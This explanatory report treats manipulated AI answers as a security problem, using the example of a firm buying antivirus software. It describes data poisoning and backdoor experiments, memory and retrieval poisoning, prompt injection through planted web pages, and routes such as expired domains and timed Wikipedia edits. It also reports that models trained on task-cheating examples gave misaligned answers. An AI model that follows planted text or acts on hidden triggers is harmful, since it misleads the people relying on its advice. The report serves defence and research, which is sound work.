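# Biased and Manipulated AI Answers as a Cybersecurity Problem

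## How AI answers are made and where they can be manipulated

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and write text. People ask chatbots built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, for facts and advice. Organisations also use them for decision support, where a person makes the decision but relies on an AI system's answer, summary or recommendation. For example, when the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 645 business buyers in August and September 2025, 45% said they had used generative AI in a recent purchase, mainly to gather information on vendors and products. A supplier, fraudster or government that can change what the AI recommends therefore has some influence over what those companies buy, even without access to their computers.

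Suppose the office manager of a small firm asks a chatbot which antivirus product the company should buy. The answer will draw on text that different people wrote at different times. Months or years earlier, the developer trained the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then shaped its behaviour with smaller sets of examples and ratings (fine-tuning). When the question arrives, the chatbot's software gives the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, anything relevant that the assistant saved from earlier conversations, the question itself and often some web pages that the software has just fetched (retrieval). An outsider or insider can interfere with any of these ingredients, with very different consequences.

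| Stage | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects | As long as the model stays in use | The developer, with difficulty |
| Fine-tuning data | The developer, its human raters, users whose chats it reuses, makers of other models it builds on | Until someone retrains the model | The developer; rarely a company that builds on the model |
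| Developer instructions | The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model | Until they edit the text | Their own staff; outsiders only from odd answers |
| Saved memory | The user, the assistant, and outsiders whose text the assistant reads | Until someone deletes the entry | The user, on looking through the entries |
| Retrieved pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the search finds | As long as the page stays up and the search keeps finding it | Site moderators, the search provider, a buyer who opens the source |

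### From the open web to the answer

Many people can influence pretraining because developers need so much text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, partner organisations, and the company's own users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source for one of the company's strongest recent models. Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in such data to change what the model does. An unscrupulous antivirus vendor, for example, might publish hundreds of fake comparison tests and wait for developers to collect them. A more careful attacker might try to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, is present, so tests that lack the trigger will not reveal it.

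An attacker does not always need to create new websites. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. To detect such changes, the dataset's publisher can issue a cryptographic hash (in effect a fingerprint) of each file, and developers can check every download against it. A matching hash shows only that the content is what the publisher saw, which may have been false from the start. Developers therefore also have to filter the data, and NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a very large collection may be very difficult. Time also favours the attacker, because years can pass between the poisoning and its use (Schneier on Security, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, 2025).

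Fewer people have access to the fine-tuning data, but the number can still be large because developers often collect examples and ratings from many participants. Users can also poison a model that learns from them. NIST gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from its Twitter conversations in 2016. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Manipulation can also come through the supply chain. If the office manager's firm builds its purchasing assistant on a downloaded model, the assistant inherits whatever the model's maker put there. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both a later user's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

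The developer's instructions, called the system prompt, are the easiest input to change and among the hardest for the buyer to inspect. They are written in ordinary prose, placed before the user's question, and specify the model's role and how it should answer. A software reseller that runs a shopping assistant could add a line instructing the model to favour high-margin products, and the office manager would see only a recommendation that seemed helpful.

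An assistant may also save information specific to its user, such as a note that this firm prefers a certain vendor. The note is convenient if the manager stated that preference last spring. But if it came from a web page that the manager once asked the assistant to summarise, someone has committed memory poisoning, which means planting a false fact or instruction in what an assistant saves between conversations. The same essay on Schneier on Security explains that this is hard to clean up because a summary of the conversation keeps the planted text, and wiping the record also deletes useful context.

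Retrieval brings in the newest text and the text most exposed to manipulation, but models differ in how often they use it. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 shopping questions from the Italian market to three AI services, with web search on and off and with several buyer profiles, and collected 19,200 answers. When search was available, GPT-5.5 used it in 98% of calls and Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 44%. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it for a recommendation in each of 42 product categories, and it never searched. The office manager therefore cannot assume that a recommendation rests on recent information. Training also influences what a model searches for. On travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, before it had seen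 any web pages, compared with 7% of the least popular brands.

When a search does run, it returns more than the vendors' own sites. In 36% of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues could check against the retrieved sources, the brand's name appeared only on third-party pages. For antivirus software, those pages would come from reviewers, forum users and sites that earn a commission on sales. Retrieval poisoning means planting content where a system will fetch it, in order to change the answer without changing the model. The planted page can contain false claims, which the model then uses as evidence, or a sentence telling the model to recommend a certain product. The second method is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outsider as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because, as NIST explains, the model receives data and instructions through the same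 channel.

### Integrity when nobody has broken in

Security specialists traditionally protect three properties of information: confidentiality (it stays secret), availability (it stays accessible) and integrity (nobody has changed or corrupted it without authority). NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* lists more than twenty definitions from US government documents, most of which are based on this idea of unauthorised change.

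Applied literally, that definition misses a lot of manipulation. For example, someone with an ordinary forum account could post a false claim that the best antivirus product on the market leaks customer data. If the forum allowed the post, the search engine found it, and the chatbot copied it accurately, the office manager would get advice written by a stranger even though nobody had altered a file without permission.

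*The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) defines integrity broadly as data being correct from the moment of collection through every later use. The essay argues that a system that cannot guarantee accuracy has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody tampered with anything. It compares this with a website that leaves personal data exposed, which counts as a privacy breach whether or not anyone looked. The comparison is fair, but the wider definition makes every wrong answer a security incident, and a security team that has to treat typos and sabotage alike will handle neither well.

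A better fix is to keep the idea of authority but apply it to the answer instead of the web page. The forum's owner allowed the stranger to post, but the firm never allowed the stranger to steer its purchasing. NIST's 2025 guidance takes roughly this approach. It defines an integrity violation by its effect, which is that an attacker makes the system fail at its intended job and produce output that serves the attacker, who can then exploit users' trust in the system. The statutory definition of integrity in the NIST glossary also includes authenticity, and a review by an invented customer is not authentic even if no one has altered its text.

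The intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello gives hypothetical business examples in OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must*: a security analyst receives threat reports based on manipulated reporting, a programmer accepts bad code that came from a poisoned repository, and a bank invests based on false economic news. In each case, the model works as designed. Such an attack could go on for a long time, in large part because the victim has no malware to find or stolen password to reset.

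### Four causes of the same bad recommendation

The office manager sees only a confidently worded paragraph with a product name in it. If the recommendation is bad, the cause could be an ordinary mistake, an unintended bias, a bias the developer chose, or manipulation by an outsider.

Ordinary mistakes are common enough that they should be suspected before manipulation. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance. If a model with a 59% rate got 70 out of 100 questions right, about 18 of the other 30 responses would be wrong answers, and in the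 remaining 12 the model would give a partial answer or decline. At 4%, the lowest rate on the same test, only about one would be wrong. Even without an attacker, then, a leading model guessed more often than not when it lacked the answer. The test covers factual recall in fields such as business, law and software, so a chatbot that looks things up may do better.

Bias, unlike error, has a direction, and here it means a systematic tilt in a model's answers, whether or not anyone intended it. Monaco and colleagues found that brands in the most popular fifth of their sample appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search made little difference to the link between popularity and mentions. Each tenfold increase in how often Italians googled a brand came with 0.87 more mentions per hundred answers with search off and 0.89 more with it on. Popular brands may be popular because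 they are good, so the researchers took 24 real product pages, changed only the names, and had four models rank each page among five. The pages had an average position of 3.21 under their real brand and product names and 3.65 under invented ones. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found a stronger effect with skincare products. They offered three models one real brand and nine fictional ones with identical specifications, and the models never recommended a fictional brand. The effect was probably stronger because the models had only the names to go on.

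*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), however, tested six models and found very limited evidence that they favour popular brands. Large established brands were often missing altogether, and the models leaned towards premium brands for cordless drills and hiking jackets. Parikh asked 102 models first to name a brand, then to recommend one and commit to a pick. The most common answer changed in 26 of 42 categories, including from Nike to Brooks for running shoes and from Chrome to Firefox for browsers. In the page-swapping experiment, a famous rival's name helped the page no more than an obscure rival's, but both helped more than an invented name. Being known at all seems to matter much more than being the market leader. In antivirus software, this would put a new company at a disadvantage if nobody had written about it before the model's training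 ended.

Nobody appears to have planned this. Parikh looked for the origin in three openly documented models and found that their picks shifted by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference training, a kind of fine-tuning in which the model learns which of two answers is better. Yet in one model's training data, the preferred answer recommended the brand in only three of 260,000 pairs, so a developer who searched that data for suspicious product placement would find almost nothing. Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the other AI models that developers use to judge which answers are better, but the evidence is partial.

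A developer can also choose a bias, through fine-tuning or the system prompt, for commercial, political or legal reasons. A chosen bias can look identical to an accidental one from the outside. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Anthropic's own product, Claude, in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. That might be a deliberate choice or a by-product of training a model to know its own name. Google's models, by contrast, recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. Establishing intent requires internal evidence, such as the system prompt or training records.

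Manipulation by an outsider can resemble any of the others, because it may produce a single false claim or a consistent slant. It differs in that someone placed text at one of the stages in the table to get that result, and will probably adapt if the text stops working.

The remedy depends on the cause. Checking an answer against its source catches many mistakes, as does using a model that more readily answers "I don't know". Neither helps much against retrieval poisoning, where the source itself is the problem. Schneier on Security makes the same point about AI agents, which can interpret their inputs accurately and still end up corrupt. Fact-checking also misses bias, because every statement in a biased recommendation can be true. Measuring answers over many questions will reveal the bias, and the buyer can reduce it a little by asking more specific questions. In Monaco and colleagues'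 audit, the link between popularity and mentions weakened by roughly a tenth to a fifth when the question included a short description of the buyer and budget. If the developer chose the bias, reporting it as a bug won't help, and the buyer needs a second supplier, an outside audit or a rule that forces disclosure. If an outsider planted text, somebody has to find and remove it, which can mean deleting one saved memory or retraining a model, and then block the route it came by.

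A few simple tests help tell the causes apart. The office manager can ask the question several times, then try it with web search off, from a new account with no saved memory, and on another company's model. A wrong fact that changes between attempts is probably a guess. A recommendation that disappears when search is off points to the retrieved pages, and one that disappears on the new account points to memory. These tests are not conclusive, because models share training sources and can repeat the same mistake consistently.

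### What attackers want, and how to judge whether they got it

People may interfere with the antivirus answer for different reasons. A fraudster wants the firm to download a fake product or pay a fake supplier. A vendor wants sales. A government may want to sway opinion, for example by convincing a foreign public that a rival country's software is spyware. A saboteur wants the firm to end up with weak protection, or with an assistant so unreliable that staff stop using it. *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, an opinion piece by Rickli and Knappe for the World Economic Forum, similarly distinguishes attackers who want money, through extortion or fraud, from those who want to undermine established authority. It adds that companies face attempts to move their share price with false news.

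How much manipulation an attacker needs depends on the aim. A fraudster can profit from one victim in ten thousand, so an attack that nearly always fails may still be worthwhile. A saboteur needs one particular firm to get the wrong answer at the right time. A persuasion campaign has to reach many people repeatedly. A vendor would be happy to move up one place in a list, but honest rewording may not achieve even that. When Monaco and colleagues rewrote product pages to appeal to AI systems without changing any facts, the pages gained about 0.02 of a position. They note that earlier experiments that did overcome a famous brand's advantage had used unverified or made-up clinical claims. Attackers can make such claims too, so the small gain from honest rewording is not very reassuring.

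Reports of manipulated AI often run together three questions that are worth putting to every case separately. Did the content reach the system? Did it change the answer? Did the answer change a decision? An attack on a decision has to get through all three, so its chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(content reaches the system) × P(answer changes, given that it did) × P(decision changes, given that the answer did)

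With invented figures of 50%, 40% and 10%, the result is 2%, or twenty purchases for every thousand firms that ask. That would be enough for a fraudster but might be too few for a propagandist. An estimate that stopped at the first step would be 50%, which is 25 times too high.

Showing that planted text changed an answer requires asking the same question with and without that text, enough times to rule out chance. Finding the same brands in the answers and the retrieved pages is not enough. On GPT-5.5, 95.5% of the brands in the answers also appeared in at least one page that the model had retrieved, but the tilt towards popular brands was just as strong with search off, so the model may have named many of those brands anyway.

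The third question is the hardest and has the least evidence. *AI Research Chatbots Have Major Impact on Software Purchasing Decisions* reports a survey of software buyers by G2, a software review site, in which 85% said they thought more highly of a vendor that a chatbot had recommended, while 64% said they met inaccurate recommendations often or very often. G2 has an interest in the subject, and the same respondents rated citations from review sites as the most reassuring part of an AI answer. In Gartner's survey, buyers consulted an average of seven sources for a purchase, and 69% said they preferred to check AI-generated information with a sales representative. That offers some protection, though the representative has a product to sell. Both surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and people may defer to a machine more than they realise, a tendency psychologists call automation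 bias. To find out whether a false answer changes what the office manager buys, researchers have to give some buyers the false answer and others the true one, and compare what they choose.

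## Planting false content in training data: two controlled experiments

An antivirus vendor who wants to poison pretraining data with fake product tests has to decide how many to publish. Earlier research expressed the amount needed as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the required share were constant, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

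### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this assumption is wrong for at least one kind of attack. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data for each combination and trained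 every version three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise. This attack has little use beyond sabotage, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model was trained to answer questions. They gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the text it produced. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

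With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, the share of poisoned text works out as follows:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than twenty times their share for the largest model. The attack still worked about equally well on both. The models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

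The attack's success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The trigger probably matters too. It almost never occurs in clean text, so the rest of the 260 billion tokens contain almost nothing that would teach the model a different response to it. Whatever the explanation, a larger dataset makes the attack easier, because it has more places to plant documents and the number needed stays the same.

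The team then checked whether this held for a subtler change than gibberish. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from partway through its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, adding examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. One poisoned version scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of general ability, so a developer who looked only at test scores would not have noticed the change.

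In fine-tuning, the numbers were smaller still. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, and it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. They fitted a formula to those runs, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

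success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples when the training set grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data points, so this one describes their runs but may not hold in general.

Further training weakened the backdoors. When the researchers continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. In the Llama experiments, where all the poisoned examples came before the clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 such examples almost removed the backdoor from Pythia, and 100 cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

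That last result is encouraging for backdoors that unlock harmful requests, because developers already train models to refuse such requests. It is less encouraging for the office manager, because developers probably don't routinely train models to correct claims about antivirus software. The team also did not put its 72 pretrained models through realistic safety training, and it states that it has not demonstrated an attack from start to finish. The earlier studies that Souly and colleagues review found mixed results. In one, backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

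### Triggered behaviour and false beliefs

Souly and colleagues trained these models to respond automatically to a trigger. None of the models came to repeat a false claim as fact to anyone who asks. The researchers mention "belief manipulation" as a separate kind of attack, but they did not test it, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned data. Their figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of how many it would take to convince a chatbot that an antivirus product leaks customer data.

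Planting a lie about a well-known product could well take more poisoned documents than planting a backdoor, because thousands of honest reviews would counteract the lie, while nothing in the clean data competes with a backdoor's trigger. The share of poisoned documents might then matter again, measured against everything written about that product instead of the whole dataset. If so, a new product with ten web pages about it would be much easier to smear than a famous one. This is a guess, because the team did not run that experiment. The lie would also be easier to discover than a backdoor, because it has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, where anyone who asked the right one would see it.

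Model size is a smaller worry. The result held over a twentyfold range of sizes with no sign of weakening, and I see no reason to expect it to stop holding above 13 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are probably far larger than that, though, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

### Vaccine misinformation in a medical model

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, a popular public training dataset that includes medical literature. They found that even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ. The team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, a press report that quotes the paper.

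In the vaccine experiment, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation from 2,000 of these articles, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The articles averaged about 500 tokens, the length of a short web page. The experiment used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and about six times the share of training tokens. The comparison is loose because one team counted harmful statements and the other measured gibberish, but it fits the suspicion that teaching a model a false belief takes more poisoned data than teaching it to produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

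How serious a 4.8% increase is depends on how often the model gave harmful answers before the poisoning, and on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of its answers were already harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise the rate to about 10.5%, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 14.8%. Either way, the poison made harmful answers somewhat more common, whereas the German backdoor at its strongest worked almost every time. An increase like this might be enough for someone spreading propaganda, but not for someone trying to sabotage a particular hospital.

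NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann leads the team, reports that the most popular open medical benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. This is probably because the benchmarks cover all of medicine, while an attacker needs to target only one topic. If an exam has 1,000 questions and ten concern vaccines, a model that gets all ten wrong loses one percentage point, which looks like normal variation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on the clinical use of LLMs, concludes that a good benchmark score cannot be the main evidence of safety. It recommends that developers and health systems test specifically for planted misinformation.

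Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software compares the relationships asserted in an answer with those in the graph and flags any that do not match. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs from poisoned models. NYU Langone adds that it runs in close to real time on consumer hardware and works with any model. A hospital would not need to know how a model was poisoned, or whether it was, because the check would also catch honest mistakes.

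Besides the check's sensitivity, a hospital needs to know how often it flags harmless answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and that the check wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 92 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so about five out of six warnings would waste a doctor's time. People who get that many false alarms soon stop reading the warnings.

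The approach also works only if someone has already recorded the correct facts. Medicine has large, carefully maintained databases of them, and whether a vaccine causes a certain disease does not change from month to month. The office manager has no similar database for antivirus software, where one update can turn a good product into a bad one. Any such database also becomes a target, because whoever can edit it can decide which answers pass.

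### How planted text reaches a training set

A successful attack depends on three probabilities: that false content gets into the training data, that it changes the model's answers, and that someone acts on those answers. Both teams added the false content themselves, which set the first probability to 100%, and then measured the second. Neither experiment measured the third, because no doctor or buyer acted on the answers.

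Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already worked on the first probability in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which examined how an attacker could get content into a dataset without guessing which parts of the web a developer would collect. One way is to buy expired domains that a dataset still lists, the weakness that NIST warns about. In each of the ten image datasets they studied, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images. To see whether anyone still downloaded from those addresses, the researchers bought some of the domains, served no content and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on their own copy of one dataset, replacing 1,000 of its 400 million images was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

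Wikipedia offers another route, because developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia rather than the live site. A false edit made just before the copying stays in that copy permanently, even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits, without making any themselves, to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English-language articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Souly and colleagues report that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents had in the largest model's data, so an attacker could fall far short of 6.5% and still exceed that share.

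To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers searched two of the image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts. The search ended in 2022 and did not cover text, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone is doing it now.

These routes have fairly good defences. Six of the datasets now come with a hash for each image, and the most widely used download tool can check them. But a strict check would also discard images that had changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly, and many of the rest had probably changed harmlessly. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed delaying the release of each copy and applying the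 corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Neither method helps much with a general web archive such as Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare it with, no editor is in charge, and honest pages often change completely. An attacker only has to run a website and wait for it to be crawled. The false text need not be visible. Oermann's team showed how someone could hide fake articles in a page's code, where a crawler would collect them but a human visitor would not see them. Governments have their own sites and can wait a long time, and researchers have found both propaganda in web archives and state media in training data.

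Having to wait for the next model is a drawback for an attacker with a deadline, who cannot know when it will appear or whether the developer's filters will drop the page. A vendor who wants sales this quarter would do better to plant content for a chatbot to retrieve. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly says that for medical tools that fetch documents, prompt injection through those documents is often more pressing than poisoned training data.

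### Filtering and deduplication

A developer's first chance to remove poisoned documents is before training. A filter for text quality would probably have removed the gibberish documents. To catch the vaccine articles, which are readable prose on a legitimate subject, a filter would have to detect that they are false. A filter that looks for odd strings that might be triggers also removes a lot of harmless material, because ordinary web text is full of such strings.

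*Follow the Gradient* (2026) points out that some filters designed for language models target backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. Harmful training data may have neither, as with the vendor's fake tests. Screening each document for dangerous content can also fail. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with enough attempts, it is possible to produce training data that passes a screening system and still makes a small research model misbehave.

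Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, would stop a vendor who posts the same fake test on 250 sites. It would have done little against the documents in the gibberish experiment, because their openings and random endings differed. It would do equally little against articles that an AI system has worded differently, and a team can now generate 150,000 of those in a day.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest accepting a claim from an untrusted page only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to pay for many sites instead of a lot of text. But deduplication deletes repeated text, so a developer who wants to use agreement as evidence has to record where the copies came from before removing them. The rule would also penalise true information that only one site has published, quite possibly including the first honest report that a product is unsafe.

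### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data as a defence against poisoned examples can do harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that their poisoned examples taught a model little or nothing until they added clean ones. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing clean data with poisoned data had almost no effect.

In the main experiment, the researchers told an open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists. Habits were already known to pass from one copy of a model to another through unrelated text like this, a phenomenon called subliminal learning, but this copy never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that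 the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists added, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Longer training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

The same thing happened in three other settings, two of which had nothing to do with copying from another model's answers.

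| What the model learned to do when the trigger was present | Poisoned examples without the clean ones | Poisoned and clean examples mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Write like someone from the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Give malicious or otherwise misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
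| Read the wrong digit in a marked image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misaligned answers are the most worrying result in the table but also the weakest, because the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the German mainly to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Later, in an ordinary chat, there are no number lists, and so no German. The clean examples show the same task without the name and without the habit. That rules out the task and leaves the name. In their formula, L is the fraction of the habit that the student shows when it meets the trigger:

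L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing how it responds to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises this to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3% however many are added.

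The experiments support that last point. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. When they replaced only half, it became less frequent but did not disappear. The number of poisoned examples matters here too, since the attack needs at least about 500 for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean examples.

These results all come from fine-tuning small models, mostly with a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their result does not contradict the earlier finding that training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The order of training seems to explain the difference. Souly and colleagues weakened backdoors by training on clean data after the poisoned data, while Clarke and colleagues strengthened them by mixing the two. A developer who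 wants to use clean data as a remedy should therefore save it for a later stage, then check whether it worked.

A company that buys training data can miss a backdoor if it tests each batch separately. Imagine that the office manager's software supplier fine-tunes a support assistant on chat logs from five contractors. It first trains a small model on each batch as a test, and all five pass. But one contractor has planted a habit in its logs, all of which open with its standard greeting. Training on those logs together with the other four batches, which cover the same kind of work without the greeting, could produce a backdoor that the greeting triggers. The supplier therefore has to test the model it trains on the final mixture. It could also strip out greetings, templates and tags that identify a source before mixing. Clarke and colleagues suggest this kind of clean-up but have not tried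 it.

### Finding a backdoor after training

After training, a developer can search a model for backdoors. Souly and colleagues describe several methods: looking for anomalies in users' prompts, trying to reconstruct likely triggers, rewording prompts so that a trigger no longer works, and comparing the model's internal patterns with those of clean models. The search is hard because a trigger can be almost anything. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to a writing style, to punctuation, or to the mention of events after the model's release, and a list of suspicious words would not include these. Ordinary test questions do not help either, since prompts with other names produced no German in Clarke and colleagues' main experiment.

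A planted belief has no trigger, so tools that search for triggers will miss it, but it does show up in ordinary answers on the subject. A developer can identify subjects an attacker would want to distort, such as vaccines, elections or security products, and ask the model many questions about each before and after every round of training. A sudden change in how favorably the model describes one antivirus brand would be a reason to inspect the data from that round.

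That look is possible only if the developer has kept provenance, a verifiable record of where each piece of data came from and what was done to it. Alber and colleagues, in a passage that Futurism quotes, mention existing calls for better data provenance. If a website turns out to be fake two years later, the developer can use this record to find out which models were trained on it and whether any are still in use, though the record will not reveal that an article is false.

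## State-controlled media in training data: a six-part study

In the experiments with gibberish and vaccine misinformation, researchers added the harmful text to the training data, but a government that controls its country's press doesn't need to plant anything. Its newspapers publish in bulk, often without paywalls, and developers collect their articles along with the rest of the web. In *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* paper from May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such text from the web into training data and then into chatbots' answers. Five of their six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. They accept that each study alone could have a more innocent explanation, and base their conclusion on how well the six fit together.

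### Official text in an open dataset

The team first needed text they could trace to the Chinese state. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl.

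The researchers scored the overlap between each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by comparing their five-word sequences. Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

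About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that named political leaders or institutions, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. The paper reports that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but this comparison is a little unfair because other sites copy Wikipedia too. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

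Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most matches were pages that shared some passages with an official article rather than full reprints, so official phrasing had apparently spread across the Chinese internet through reuse. This study shows that the text was available for developers to collect, but not that the text is false, that any commercial developer used it, or that it changed an answer.

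### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. A model can sometimes complete a passage almost word for word if the passage appeared often enough in its training data. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models reproduced the rest almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

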